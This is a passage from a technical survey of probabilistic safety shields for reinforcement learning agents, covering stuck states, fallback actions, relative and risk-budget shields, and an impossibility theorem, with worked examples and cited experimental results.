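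If the terminal controller also keeps the system inside the terminal set, the old plan can always be extended by one step, so the full planning problem remains solvable. Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller respects the limits, so their full planning problem may become unsolvable, but the second step ensures that the filter still has an action to take.

If the terminal set is the area outside the corridor, the filter would keep the agent out at any planning length, because no plan that begins by entering the corridor can end outside it. Unlike an absolute shield with too short a lookahead, a filter with a short plan blocks any move from which the agent cannot reach the terminal set within the plan.

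In their example, a motor swings a pendulum from hanging to upright, and the pendulum may overshoot by at most 5 degrees. The terminal set consists of states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging and moving slowly, with the motor off. With the filter, the controller learned to swing the pendulum up in eight practice runs, a total of 30 seconds, without breaking the limits, but it broke them when the filter was removed.

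The filter's guarantee covers all future times at a single chosen probability, which does not shrink like q^T. This is possible because the only uncertainty is model error, and the chosen probability is the chance that this error stays within its bound at every step. The taxiway aircraft does not fit this pattern because its stray turns happen independently at each step, and from every state one or two turns towards the wrong side cause a failure. It therefore has no terminal set.

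To allow for model error, the filter plans with limits tighter than the real ones, by a margin that grows along the plan. With the pendulum's settings, the margin is about 38% at the end of a 20-step plan, and a 58-step plan would have no permitted end point. The theorem also assumes a successful plan at the start and a small enough model error. It proves that a small enough error bound exists, but Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's margin by simulation. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail and put the system at risk.

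| Assumption | Where an action must exist | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No stuck | States that an obedient controller can reach | Search of a known model |
| Feasibility | Every state that is not unsafe | Best score in each state of the model |
| Realizability | Every observation and every state of the shield's memory | Logical proof, given the system's motion |
| Recursive feasibility | Every state reached after a first successful plan | Proof for the terminal set, a plan at the start, and a bound on model error |

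### Deleting the actions that lead to stuck states

If the no-stuck premise fails, a designer can change the shield until it holds. For a finite model, the procedure is short:

1. Calculate the shield's action sets and mark every stuck state.
2. In the remaining states, delete each action that has any chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Mark each state that has lost its last action. If there are any, return to step 2.

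The procedure leaves unsafe states unmarked because the risk limit already restricts the chance of entering them. Each repetition marks at least one more state, so the number of repetitions cannot exceed the number of states.

When it ends, every remaining action leads only to unsafe states or to states that still have an action. A controller that starts in a state with a remaining action and takes only such actions will therefore always have another one available unless it fails, so the no-stuck premise holds by construction. Each remaining action also passed the original test, so the bound q^T applies if the initial state still has an action.

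The procedure deletes no more actions than necessary. Suppose some smaller shield never gets stuck, and consider the first of its actions that the procedure would delete. That action must lead to a marked state. But the smaller shield also allows an action in that state, and the procedure has not yet deleted it, so the state cannot be marked. The procedure therefore deletes none of the smaller shield's actions.

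In the corridor with λ = 0 and n = 3, cells 1 to 4 are stuck. The procedure deletes the move from cell 5 to cell 4, marks cell 5, and then deletes the action that enters the corridor. The agent can still turn away. A lookahead of 5 gives the same result. At zero risk, the procedure turns any shield with a finite lookahead into the shield with an unlimited one.

The example with B and X, where q = 0.9, shows the costs. X is stuck, and "go" leads there with probability 10/11, so the procedure deletes "go". The outcome depends on what else the agent can do in B:

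- **Without "wait":** B has no action left, so the procedure marks it. Only the haven remains, and an agent that starts in B has no guarantee. Yet a careful controller that takes "go" and then the better action in X would stay safe forever with probability 0.9, exactly the required level.
- **With "wait":** B keeps one action, which carries no risk. The worst obedient controller's chance of surviving two steps rises from 1/11 to 1. But the agent can never leave B, so if its task is in the haven, it will never complete it.

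On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 1, the procedure removes all 15 states. It starts with two stuck states, and the number of marked states then rises to 6, 11 and 15. Every command has at least a 5% chance of producing each of the three moves, so if one move leads to a marked state, all three commands can lead there. With n = 0, the procedure has nothing to remove.

The procedure also needs a complete model. If wind can push a waiting agent from B into X and the model omits this, the reduced shield allows "wait" and the agent can still get stuck. The model must include what the agent can perceive as well. In Scarbro and Mangal's four benchmarks, the shields for known states already keep the system in a closed set, but uncertain perception still caused stuck runs in three of the benchmarks.

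### Counting a stuck state as a failure

Deletion allows some risk of a crash but no risk of a stuck state. At λ = 0.1, it allows an action with a 10% chance of causing a crash but removes one with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a stuck state. A more balanced method counts both as losses and limits their combined probability.

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, provide the tool for this. A controlled invariant set is a region in which a suitable controller can keep the system. In the probabilistic version, from every state in the set C, some policy keeps the system in C for N steps with probability at least ε. To find the largest such set:

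1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Calculate each state's highest probability of staying within the current set for N steps.
3. Remove the states where it is below ε, and repeat until nothing changes.

With N = n + 1 and ε = q, the first round removes exactly the stuck states of an absolute shield. The next round treats them as failures, which may bring other states below q. Gao and colleagues prove that the procedure ends after finitely many rounds in a finite model, and that any set it finds is the largest of its kind. For continuous systems, they divide the states and actions into a grid and raise the required probability to cover the rounding error. The added margin grows with N, so longer predictions need a finer grid.

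A small change to the example shows the probabilistic method's advantage over deletion. Suppose "go" leads to the haven with probability 0.95 and to X with probability 0.05, and B also has "wait". Deletion still removes "go". The probabilistic method removes X but keeps B and the haven, and "go" keeps the agent within that set with probability 0.95. The action passes at q = 0.9, so the agent can reach the haven. With the original probabilities, "go" keeps the agent in the set with probability only 1/11, so both methods block it.

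Scarbro and Mangal describe how to turn such a set into a shield by allowing, in each state of C, only the actions that keep the system in C with probability at least γ. If γ is no higher than ε, every state in C has such an action, because the first action of the policy that keeps the system there qualifies. Any controller that starts in C and takes only allowed actions then stays in C for T steps with probability at least γ^T. With γ = q, this is the same formula as in Theorem 1, but it requires only that the system starts in C and no longer assumes that stuck states don't occur.

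The set's level ε applies only to the best policy, so it gives a weaker guarantee for an arbitrary controller. With N = 10 and ε = 0.9, a controller that follows the best policy and restarts it every ten steps stays in C for 30 steps with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729. For a controller that only obeys a shield with γ = 0.9, the lower bound is 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042.

The initial state can drop out here too. On the taxiway, all 15 states form an invariant set at a level of 0.9 over one decision. Over two decisions, the procedure removes every state at 0.9 but keeps all 15 at 0.855. Lengthening N without lowering ε requires more safety per step, which the system may not be able to provide.

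The requirement is even stricter over an unlimited time. Gao and colleagues note that any set in which the system can stay forever with probability at least ε > 0 contains a robust invariant set, where some action is certain to keep the system inside. In the example with B and X, the haven is such a set, but the taxiway contains none.

### Where a safe stop exists

These assumptions are much easier to accept when the system has a reliable way to stop. Suppose one action stops the system with probability at least q from every state that is not unsafe, and a stopped system cannot fail. That action then scores at least q with any lookahead, so no state is stuck. For the taxiway aircraft at q = 0.9, a brake that worked nine times out of ten would prevent stuck states even with n = 6, where eight of the 15 states are currently stuck. An engineer would only have to measure how reliably the brake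 works in the worst position.

A stop that takes several steps must have the same reliability from every state along the way. Otherwise the first step may pass the safety check because its average outcome is good, and an unlucky outcome may then leave the system stuck partway through the stop.

Stopping must also count as safe. The offline shielding method requires the robot to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, so a robot that stands still forever violates the requirement. Under this method, a safe stop satisfies feasibility only if the designer makes the stopped state a target or uses a requirement that only forbids unsafe states.

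Many systems have no default safe action. Kim and colleagues point out that such an action "is not always feasible in complex and dynamic environments". An aircraft in flight cannot halt, and a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision. In such systems, assuming that some action always passes the safety check can exclude the most dangerous situations from the analysis. On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 1, assuming that the controller never gets stuck would overstate the worst-case safety over four decisions almost fourfold.

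## What can a system do once it is stuck, and what guarantee remains?

If a system can get stuck, its guarantee depends on its fallback, which is what it does when the shield allows no action. As before, h is the lowest probability that a stuck system avoids failure for the rest of the run. The bound q^T still holds if h is at least q.

### Letting the agent decide

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) describes an early shield with no special fallback. The shield ran the game's emulator a few steps ahead and blocked every action that could not be continued safely. If no action passed this check, the agent's original choice went through. This still met the paper's definition of bounded safety, which requires a safe action only where one exists and so does not cover h.

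With a lookahead of five steps, the shield prevented all violations that depend only on the last few frames, such as overheating the gun in the game Assault. But 26 of the 43 safety properties failed in every run of one agent, with or without the shield, and 21 failed in every run of another. Some failures begin too early for a short lookahead to prevent them. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins.

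Reverting to the agent's choice does little harm in these games because, after the random start, they are deterministic and the emulator predicts them exactly. If no safe path exists, failure is unavoidable and every fallback has h = 0. In a probabilistic system, by contrast, the best action in a stuck state may score 0.899 when 0.9 is required, and if the agent chooses instead, it may pick a far worse one.

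### Halting and handing over to a person

Scarbro and colleagues list several possible failsafe actions for an aircraft that is stuck because its camera images are unclear: take another reading, go straight, halt, or alert a human operator. They do not study which one to choose, but the options differ greatly in h.

For halting, h is the probability that the stop succeeds and the stopped system stays safe. A taxiing aircraft can often brake, so h may be close to 1. An aircraft in flight has to land first, which takes many steps with risks of their own.

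For a handover, h depends on whether the system survives until the person has control, and on how well the person then controls it. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is at the far left, pointing left, and the person needs two decision steps to take over. If the aircraft uses the safest commands in the meantime, it survives both steps with probability 0.855. If it goes straight, it survives the first step with probability 0.05.

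With q = 0.9 and n = 0, going straight is a risky failsafe, because an unclear image leaves the aircraft stuck only if it might be in one of the two states where going straight fails with probability 0.95. Going straight is almost harmless in the other 13 states.

Taking another image can help when the aircraft's true state has an allowed action and only the first image is unclear. But the aircraft must take the new image before it moves any further, and that image must differ enough from the first to resolve the uncertainty.

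### Taking the least risky action

A system that can neither stop nor wait for help can take the action with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose the fallback then keeps control and follows the safest policy until the end of the run. From a stuck state s with r steps left, the system survives with probability V_r(s), so h is the lowest V_r(s) over the reachable stuck states. Since V_r never rises with r, finding h requires only the earliest time at which the system can reach each stuck state. On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 1, getting stuck takes at least two decisions, so in a run of four decisions, h = V_2 = 0.855.

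The fallback has to look ahead to the end of the run, which may be further than the shield does. Suppose λ = 0.1 and n = 3, and a stuck agent has two actions:

- "Tunnel" leads into the five-cell corridor with probability 0.89 and otherwise causes a crash.
- "Exit" leads to a haven with probability 0.85 and otherwise causes a crash.

The shield scores "tunnel" at 0.89 and "exit" at 0.85, because the end of the corridor lies beyond its lookahead. A fallback that uses these scores chooses "tunnel", and the agent is certain to crash within six steps. A fallback with a long enough lookahead chooses "exit", which raises h from 0 to 0.85.

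Returning control to the agent after one safe action also lowers h. Suppose the haven in the example with B and X, where q = 0.9, is replaced with a depot where the agent can either wait without risk or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it to the depot. An agent that always waits there never fails, so the depot has value 1 and the better action in X still scores 0.89.

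If the fallback keeps control, the agent survives from X with probability 0.89. If the fallback gives up control at the depot, the agent may gamble at every step after that, because each gamble scores exactly 0.9 and passes the safety check. If nine steps remain when the agent is in X and it takes every gamble, it survives with probability 0.89 · 0.9⁸, or about 0.38.

### When one safe action is enough for q^T

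Although h is much lower in the depot example, the original bound still holds. Over ten steps, the worst obedient controller survives with probability 0.384, which is above the bound of 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The following condition explains why. It is not in Scarbro and colleagues' paper, but it has a short proof.

Suppose the fallback always takes the action with the highest shield score, and every reachable stuck state s satisfies

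V_{n+1}(s) ≥ q · V_n(s).

Looking one step further reduces the stuck state's value by at most a fraction λ, so q^T holds even if the agent regains control whenever it has an allowed action.

Let U_r(s) be the probability that the worst obedient controller survives r steps from s with this fallback. The proof shows by induction that U_r(s) ≥ q^r · V_n(s).

1. For r = 0, the claim is true because V_n is at most 1, and 0 in unsafe states.
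2. If the claim is true for r, an action with score x gives a survival probability of at least q^r · x over r + 1 steps.
3. In a state with an allowed action, x is at least q, so the agent survives with probability at least q^(r+1).
4. In a stuck state, the fallback's action has x = V_{n+1}(s), which is at least q · V_n(s). The claim is therefore also true for r + 1.

The initial state has an allowed action, so step 3 gives q^T for the whole run.

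The far-left state on the taxiway meets the condition at n = 1, since 0.855 is more than 0.9 · 0.9. X also meets it, even though its safest action falls short of 0.9 for the next step. Cell 4 of the corridor fails it because V_3 is 1 there and V_4 is 0. The condition therefore rules out the sudden drops in value that a short lookahead can miss.

Uncertain perception makes the least risky action harder to identify. One controller in Scarbro and colleagues' experiments chose the allowed command with the lowest worst-case risk over all the predicted states. When no command is allowed, the same rule can serve as a fallback if it considers every command. For an aircraft at the far left with an unknown heading, the rule chooses a right turn. This turn is safe with probability only 0.1 in its worst case, when the aircraft points right, but the other two commands are safe with probability 0.05 in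 theirs.

### Relaxing the limit

A designer can also change the shield to accept a riskier action. According to the survey by Könighofer and colleagues, when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

If the designer lowers the required level everywhere, Theorem 1 applies with the new level. On the taxiway with n = 1, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.855 leaves no state stuck but reduces the lower bound over four decisions from 0.656 to 0.534. The actual worst case is 0.817, because the shield also allows riskier commands in states that were never stuck. If the designer lowers the level only at the far left and its mirror image, the worst case is 0.864 and the original bound of 0.656 still holds.

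*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the limit separately in each state. If no action passes, the method allows the safest action, which is the one closest to the limit, and every action whose score is within κ of it. With κ = 0, only the safest action remains. The experiments used κ = 0.01 for Pac-Man, 0.02 for a grid with holes in the ice, and 0.05 for randomly generated models. For a fourth benchmark, a boat near a waterfall, the paper gives 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, and the larger value could allow almost any action.

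The paper's safety theorem does not cover relaxed states, but a weaker bound is easy to derive. If the best action in a stuck state scores v, every allowed action there scores at least v − κ, and the system survives the next step with at least that probability. Let c be the lowest value of v − κ over the reachable stuck states. If the system spends at most k of its T steps in such states, it avoids failure with probability at least

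q^(T−k) · c^k,

provided c is not negative. Take q = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and a best score of 0.985, so that c = 0.975. Over 30 steps, the bound falls from 0.740 to 0.707 if at most three steps are relaxed, and to 0.468 if all of them may be.

The rule can also let the agent take greater risks in a more dangerous state, because the lowest allowed score jumps when the best action's score crosses q. With q = 0.8 and κ = 0.05, the rule allows actions that score as low as 0.74 in a state whose best action scores 0.79. In a slightly safer state, where the best action scores 0.81, it allows nothing below 0.8.

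In the randomly generated models, the shielded policies had a slightly negative average reward when data was scarce. Only unsafe states carry a negative reward in these benchmarks, so some of these policies must have had a chance of reaching one. The shielded policies still did better than the unshielded ones. The averages cover whole runs and do not show how much of the risk came from relaxed states.

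Changing the limit during operation can also create stuck states. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tighten the limit when an agent's new behaviour approaches unsafe regions. This reduces the risk per action, but it may leave the agent with no allowed action near those regions.

### A backup controller with somewhere to go

With a backup controller, engineers can verify part of the fallback in advance. If they simply add a backup to an absolute shield, h is the lowest probability that the backup succeeds from any reachable stuck state. In the corridor, h is still 0 because the agent cannot turn back. The recovery-based shield described earlier avoids this because it lets the agent act only if the backup can very probably return the system to a safe region.

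*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, applies such a check to systems with continuous motion and initially unknown dynamics. The backup is a linear controller that steers towards a balance point, such as a pole standing upright on a cart. The designer has to supply both this controller and a safe region around the balance point that the system never leaves while the backup is in control.

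The shield learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The margin is wide where the model has little data. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the result of the agent's action, followed by the backup's actions, for N steps in total.
2. It represents the uncertainty at each step as an ellipsoid around the predicted state. The ellipsoid reflects sensor noise, disturbances and lack of data.
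3. It allows the agent's action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup's region. Otherwise, the backup acts.

With a permitted risk of ε_t = 0.0001 at each step, the lower bound on safety over 1,000 steps is 0.90.

The bound requires that the system start inside the backup's region and that the backup keep it there under any disturbances and sensor noise. The second requirement is demanding because the paper models sensor noise as Gaussian, which is unbounded. The dynamics must also be smooth enough, and the learned model's error must stay within its stated margin, which the theorem guarantees only with probability 1 − δ.

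Finally, the predicted states must be close to normally distributed. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed Goodall and Belardinelli's statistical tests for this. The predictions in the four obstacle-avoidance tasks failed from step 12 to step 20, the last step tested. With 5,000 samples each, the tests detect even small departures from normality, so the effect on safety may be minor.

The size of the ellipsoids is a more definite problem. The paper uses the cut-off for a one-dimensional normal distribution. In the four-dimensional cart-pole task with ε_t = 0.0001, the resulting ellipsoid contains about 99.2% of the probability, but the proof assumes at least 99.99%. The error matters less at a single flat boundary, where only the probability beyond that boundary counts, but a rigorous bound needs a correction.

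In the experiments, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training in any of the ten tasks, with five training runs per task. In seven tasks, its average reward was the highest or tied for highest among the fully safe methods. Two methods that only limit the average number of violations often got higher rewards, but one of them broke the safety rules in every run of several tasks. The shielded agent also broke some rules early in training, before its model was accurate, so the guarantee does not cover that period.

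In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward. The backup took over at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot stayed perfectly safe but earned exactly the reward for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the size of its verified region, and describe finding larger regions for such machines as an open challenge.

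A learned backup does not require a known controller, but it has no verified region. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a separate policy to keep expected safety costs low and switches to it when a learned model of the game predicts a violation. The paper gives probabilistic bounds on how accurately the shield predicts violations, but not on how often the backup then prevents them, so h still has to be measured.

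### A warning and a diagnosis

Scarbro and colleagues also suggest treating a stuck state as an early warning that further autonomous control is risky. In a long corridor with λ = 0, the agent gets stuck n + 1 steps before the crash, so a longer lookahead gives more notice even when it is too short to keep the agent out of the corridor. The extra time is useful only if somebody has an option that the model lacks, such as an emergency brake.

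The alarm could also include the best action's score, which the shield has already calculated, so an operator can judge how serious the situation is.

A second, stricter threshold could trigger an alarm before the system gets stuck, but it might cause many false alarms. On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 1, an alarm for any best score below 0.95 would sound in 12 of the 15 states. The alarm could still come too late. When the aircraft is one position left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, its best score is 0.9925, so no alarm sounds, but a left turn passes the check with a score of 0.9075 and probably leaves the aircraft stuck.

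Before deployment, the frequency of stuck states is useful feedback for designers, as Scarbro and colleagues point out. The values in each stuck state also help to identify the cause:

| Finding | Cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The true state has an allowed action | Uncertain perception | Better sensors or another reading |
| The true state is stuck and V_n(s) ≥ q | Lookahead too short | A longer lookahead |
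| The true state is stuck and V_n(s) < q | Averaging over next states, or an earlier fallback action | A different risk limit, or removing the action that leads there |

On the taxiway with n = 1, the far-left state has V_1 = 0.9, which suggests that the short lookahead is why it is stuck. Extending the lookahead to n = 2 makes getting stuck much less likely in the worst case. The far-left state remains stuck, but V_2 is 0.855, so the remaining cases come from averaging. Extending the lookahead further is therefore the wrong remedy, and at n = 6 it does harm.

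## Can a shield be built that never runs out of actions?

A shield that always allows at least one action is easy to build, but it is hard to build one that also limits the risk of the whole run without blocking most of the actions the agent would otherwise take.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

The relative shield of Jansen and colleagues has a strictness factor δ between 0 and 1. An action's predicted risk is one minus its score, and the shield allows action a in state s exactly when

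δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s.

With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, every action passes.

The safest action passes for every δ, because multiplying its risk by a number no larger than 1 cannot increase it. In the stuck state X, where the two actions have risks of 0.11 and 1, a relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows the action with risk 0.11. With unlimited lookahead, the shield also leaves the best-case safety values unchanged, so it never blocks the later actions that its predictions rely on.

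Such shields have done well in tests. Jansen and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which forklifts must not collide. The learning agent completed 71% of its training runs with a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit, compared with 16% without one. In the two-player Snake game of Könighofer and colleagues, a relative shield that looked 15 steps ahead prevented every loss by collision. The agent won about 96% of games, up from 54% without the shield.

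However, the safest action may itself be very dangerous. In the five-cell corridor with a lookahead of 3, a relative shield lets the agent enter and then allows every further step, because when only one action is available, it is always the safest one. So the agent never gets stuck, but it always crashes. An absolute shield would have run out of actions in cell 4, which could have served as a warning.

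The rule is also strictest where there is least danger. On the taxiway with n = 1, the risks are:

| State of the aircraft | Smallest risk | Risk of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, pointing straight ahead | 0.005 | 0.0475 |
| At the far left, pointing left | 0.145 | 0.9525 |

With δ = 0.5, the shield tolerates a risk of 1% on the centreline and 29% at the far left. On the centreline, it allows only the straight command. A turn there is allowed only if δ is about 0.105 or less, but any δ up to 0.152 also lets an aircraft at the far left turn off the taxiway. The worst controller that obeys the shield gets through four decisions with probability 0.985 at δ = 0.5, which is the best any controller can do, and 0.054 at δ = 0.1.

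A designer can change δ during operation. Jansen and colleagues lower it when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting δ to 1 in particularly critical situations. Neither method limits the total risk.

The process of three consecutive states, in which two allowed actions together give a failure probability of 0.271, shows why that is difficult. In each of the first two states, the risky action has a predicted risk of 0.19 and the harmless one 0.1. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows both risky actions. With δ above about 0.526, it blocks both, although taking only one would give a total risk of 0.19, which is acceptable if the limit is 0.2. To allow either risky action but not both, the shield has to store which action the agent took in the first state.

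### Keeping a risk budget

Heck and colleagues define shields that take the history of the run into account. In their framework, the limit λ applies to the probability of ever failing, not to a single action. A controller is safe if its total risk is at most λ. Let r(s) be the smallest probability of ever failing from state s. Their optimistic shield works as follows:

1. Before the run, set the budget to λ − r(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.
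2. At each step, calculate how far the agent's proposed choice would raise the risk above r(s) if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. Multiply this by the probability of reaching the current point of the run, given the agent's choices so far. The result is the cost of the choice.
3. If the costs so far, including this one, are within the budget, let the choice through. Otherwise, restrict the agent to the safest actions.

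The safest actions use none of the budget, so the shield never runs out of actions to allow. In the three-state process with λ = 0.2, r is 0.1 everywhere and the budget is 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of the budget and passes. The agent reaches the second state with probability 0.9, so a second risky action would use another 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081. The total of 0.171 would exceed the budget, so the shield blocks the second action. An agent that began with the harmless action could still take the risky one later.

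The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent will behave as dangerously as possible. It allows a risky choice only if, given the agent's choices so far, the total risk would stay within λ even with the worst possible behaviour from then on and in every other course the run might have taken.

Heck and colleagues compare the two shields on an agent that tosses a coin in the first state between the risky and the harmless action:

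- **Optimistic:** if the agent acts safely afterwards, its total risk is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. The toss costs 0.045, which is within the budget of 0.1, so it passes.
- **Pessimistic:** the worst controller fails with probability 0.271, so the agent has to gain at least 0.071 in safety. The toss lowers the worst case to 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305, a gain of only 0.0405. The shield blocks it and substitutes the harmless action.

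The harmless action gains 0.081. The pessimistic shield therefore allows the risky action in the second state, and the total risk is 0.19.

Each shield has one strong guarantee. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe controller. A controller's total risk equals r(s₀) plus the sum of its costs over all possible courses of the run. No cost is negative, so if the whole sum stays within the budget, the costs along any single course do too. The pessimistic shield makes every controller safe.

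The optimistic shield does not keep the overall probability of failure within the limit λ, because it checks each branch separately against the full limit. Suppose the first step leads to one of ten states with equal probability, and in each the agent can either stop safely or cause a failure. With λ = 0.1, causing a failure in any one state adds 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 to the overall probability of failure, so the shield allows it. An agent that does so in all ten states is certain to fail. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, a drone choosing actions at random crashed in about 78% of simulated runs under an optimistic shield with a limit of 1%.

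The pessimistic shield has the opposite fault of being too restrictive. In the tests, it allowed practically no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

### The impossibility theorem

Could a better design combine the two strong guarantees? As mentioned earlier, Heck and colleagues prove that none can, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. In their five-state example for λ = 0.5, the process goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a harmless action and certain failure. Three controllers are enough for the proof:

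| Controller | In the left state | In the right state | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | Stays safe | 0.5 |
| B | Stays safe | Fails | 0.5 |
| C | Fails | Fails | 1 |

A shield that never interferes with the safe controllers A and B must allow the failing action on both sides. C makes the same choices as A on the left and as B on the right, so the shield never interferes with C either.

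Changing the first step gives the same result for other limits. Let x be the smaller of λ/2 and (1 − λ)/2. The process fails at once with probability λ − x, goes left or right with probability x each, and otherwise ends safely. A and B then have a total risk of exactly λ, while C has λ + x. For λ = 0.1, the total risk is 0.1 for A and B and 0.15 for C.

Longer memory or more computing power would not help, because neither can reveal what the agent would have done in the other branch. A designer can instead make the shield less permissive, analyse the controller in advance, or require the agent to commit before the branches divide.

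### Shields that cannot allow any more

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if letting any further controller through unchanged would make it unsafe. In the five-state example, one saturated shield allows the failing action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others divide the risk by letting the agent fail with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for a total risk of at most 0.5.

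At least one saturated shield exists for every finite model and every limit, but the general proof provides no way to build it. Heck and colleagues therefore approximate one from a log of an agent's past choices:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from the log, together with the history that led to it, and add it to what the shield allows.
3. Calculate the total risk of the worst controller that the enlarged shield would let through. Keep the addition if this is at most λ, and discard it otherwise.
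4. Continue with the next choice.

At every stage, the shield is safe and agrees with some saturated shield on every choice it has processed so far. What it accepts depends on the order of the log. In the five-state example, if the log begins with a failure on the left, the shield accepts it and later rejects a failure on the right.

The shield can also start without a log and learn during operation, but it may add choices only between runs. If it updated itself during a run, it would again let controller C through. It would add the action that fails on the left when the controller is there, and the other action when the controller is on the right, and each addition would be safe by itself. With updates between runs, the shield blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on.

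Heck and colleagues tested shields on a small slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries, with up to 87,000 states. The next table shows the results for agents trained only for reward, with λ = 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The relative shield here allows risk up to a fixed amount above the smallest. The version that multiplies the smallest risk by a factor would have blocked every risky choice, because the smallest risk at the start was zero in all four systems.

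| System | No shield | Safest actions only | Relative shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0% / 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The relative shield exceeded the limit on failure probability in two of the four systems. In the larger drone task, it happened to stay within the limit and interfered less than the safe shield. But with a random agent and a limit of 5%, the failure probability reached 10.1%.

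The log-based shield depends on the agent repeating itself. For a random agent in the smaller drone task, even a million logged steps did not make this shield more permissive than the one that allows only the safest actions, probably because a random agent rarely has the same history twice. A version that ignores history and considers only the current state did better for that agent, leaving 81.2% of choices unchanged instead of 72.2%. For the reward-trained agent in the same task, the current-state version did much worse, leaving 23.9% unchanged instead of 65.6%.

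The shields required a moderate amount of computation. Most of the log-based shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps. The version that learns during operation handled at least 700 decisions per second in the main speed test, compared with at least 2,200 for the simplest shield.

### Verifying the shielded system

The total risk is easier to control if the designer knows the controller. In *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) studied robots that a remote computer steers over a wireless network. Because of delays, each command is based on an old observation, so their model includes the last known state and all the commands the robot has carried out since.

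The shield allows every action that scores at least q. If none does, it allows only the safest action, so the controller always has an action to take. The search for q starts at 0 and raises it in small steps. Each step calculates the safety of the controller and shield together, and the search stops as soon as this reaches the target. If the target is attainable, the search must succeed, because at q = 1 the controller can take only the safest action.

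If the controller is unknown, for example because a person is steering, the designer can calculate the safety of the worst controller the shield would allow. Raising the threshold q never lowers this figure, because doing so only removes actions.

On the taxiway with n = 1, this method gives far better guarantees than the product bound for absolute shields:

| Threshold q | Worst-case safety over four decisions | q⁴ |
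|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.864 | 0.656 |
| 0.91 | 0.900 | 0.686 |
| 0.96 | 0.985 | 0.849 |

A designer who wants 95% safety over four decisions can use q = 0.96, whereas the product bound would require about 0.987. At 0.96, however, the shield in the model no longer allows a turn on the centreline.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their shield on two model cars. The rear car had to follow the other as closely as possible but stay at least 0.2 metres behind. It came too close without the shield but always kept the required distance when the shield was on. The shield made the car follow less closely when the network was slow. The average distance was less than 1.25 metres when delays were under 100 milliseconds, and about 1.5 metres when they were around 200.

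The method has two limits. A threshold verified for one controller is no longer valid if that controller continues to learn, so the designer has to use the worst-case version during training. The proof also covers only avoiding unsafe states. Narasimhan and colleagues say that the method extends to robots that must reach a goal, but the proof then needs an extra argument, because waiting for one step can score as well as moving on, and the robot could wait forever whatever the threshold.

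### Letting the agent divide its own budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing information by making the agent declare how it will use its risk. The agent carries a budget y, which is the largest probability of failure it may still incur. It starts with y = λ. At each step, it chooses an action a and also assigns a budget α(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield enforces two conditions:

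- The budgets must average no more than the current one: Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ y.
- No state may get less than it needs: α(s′) must be between r(s′) and 1.

When the agent arrives in a state, the budget it declared for that state becomes its new limit. The agent may also choose between actions at random, and the first condition then applies to the average over those actions.

This shield never runs out of actions because the agent can always take the safest action and assign each next state s′ a budget of exactly r(s′). These budgets average r(s), and the current budget y is always at least r(s), so both conditions hold.

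The expected budget also bounds the total risk. An unsafe state has r = 1, so its budget must be 1, and the probability of having failed therefore cannot exceed the expected budget. The expected budget starts at λ and never rises, so this probability stays at or below λ for any operating time.

The design removes the trap in the example with B and X. With λ = 0.1, the agent in B can choose "go" and assign a budget of 0.11 to X and 0 to the haven. The average is 10/11 · 0.11 = 0.1, so the action passes. In X, the limit is then 0.11 instead of 0.1, which is exactly enough to allow the better action, and the shield still blocks the action that always crashes.

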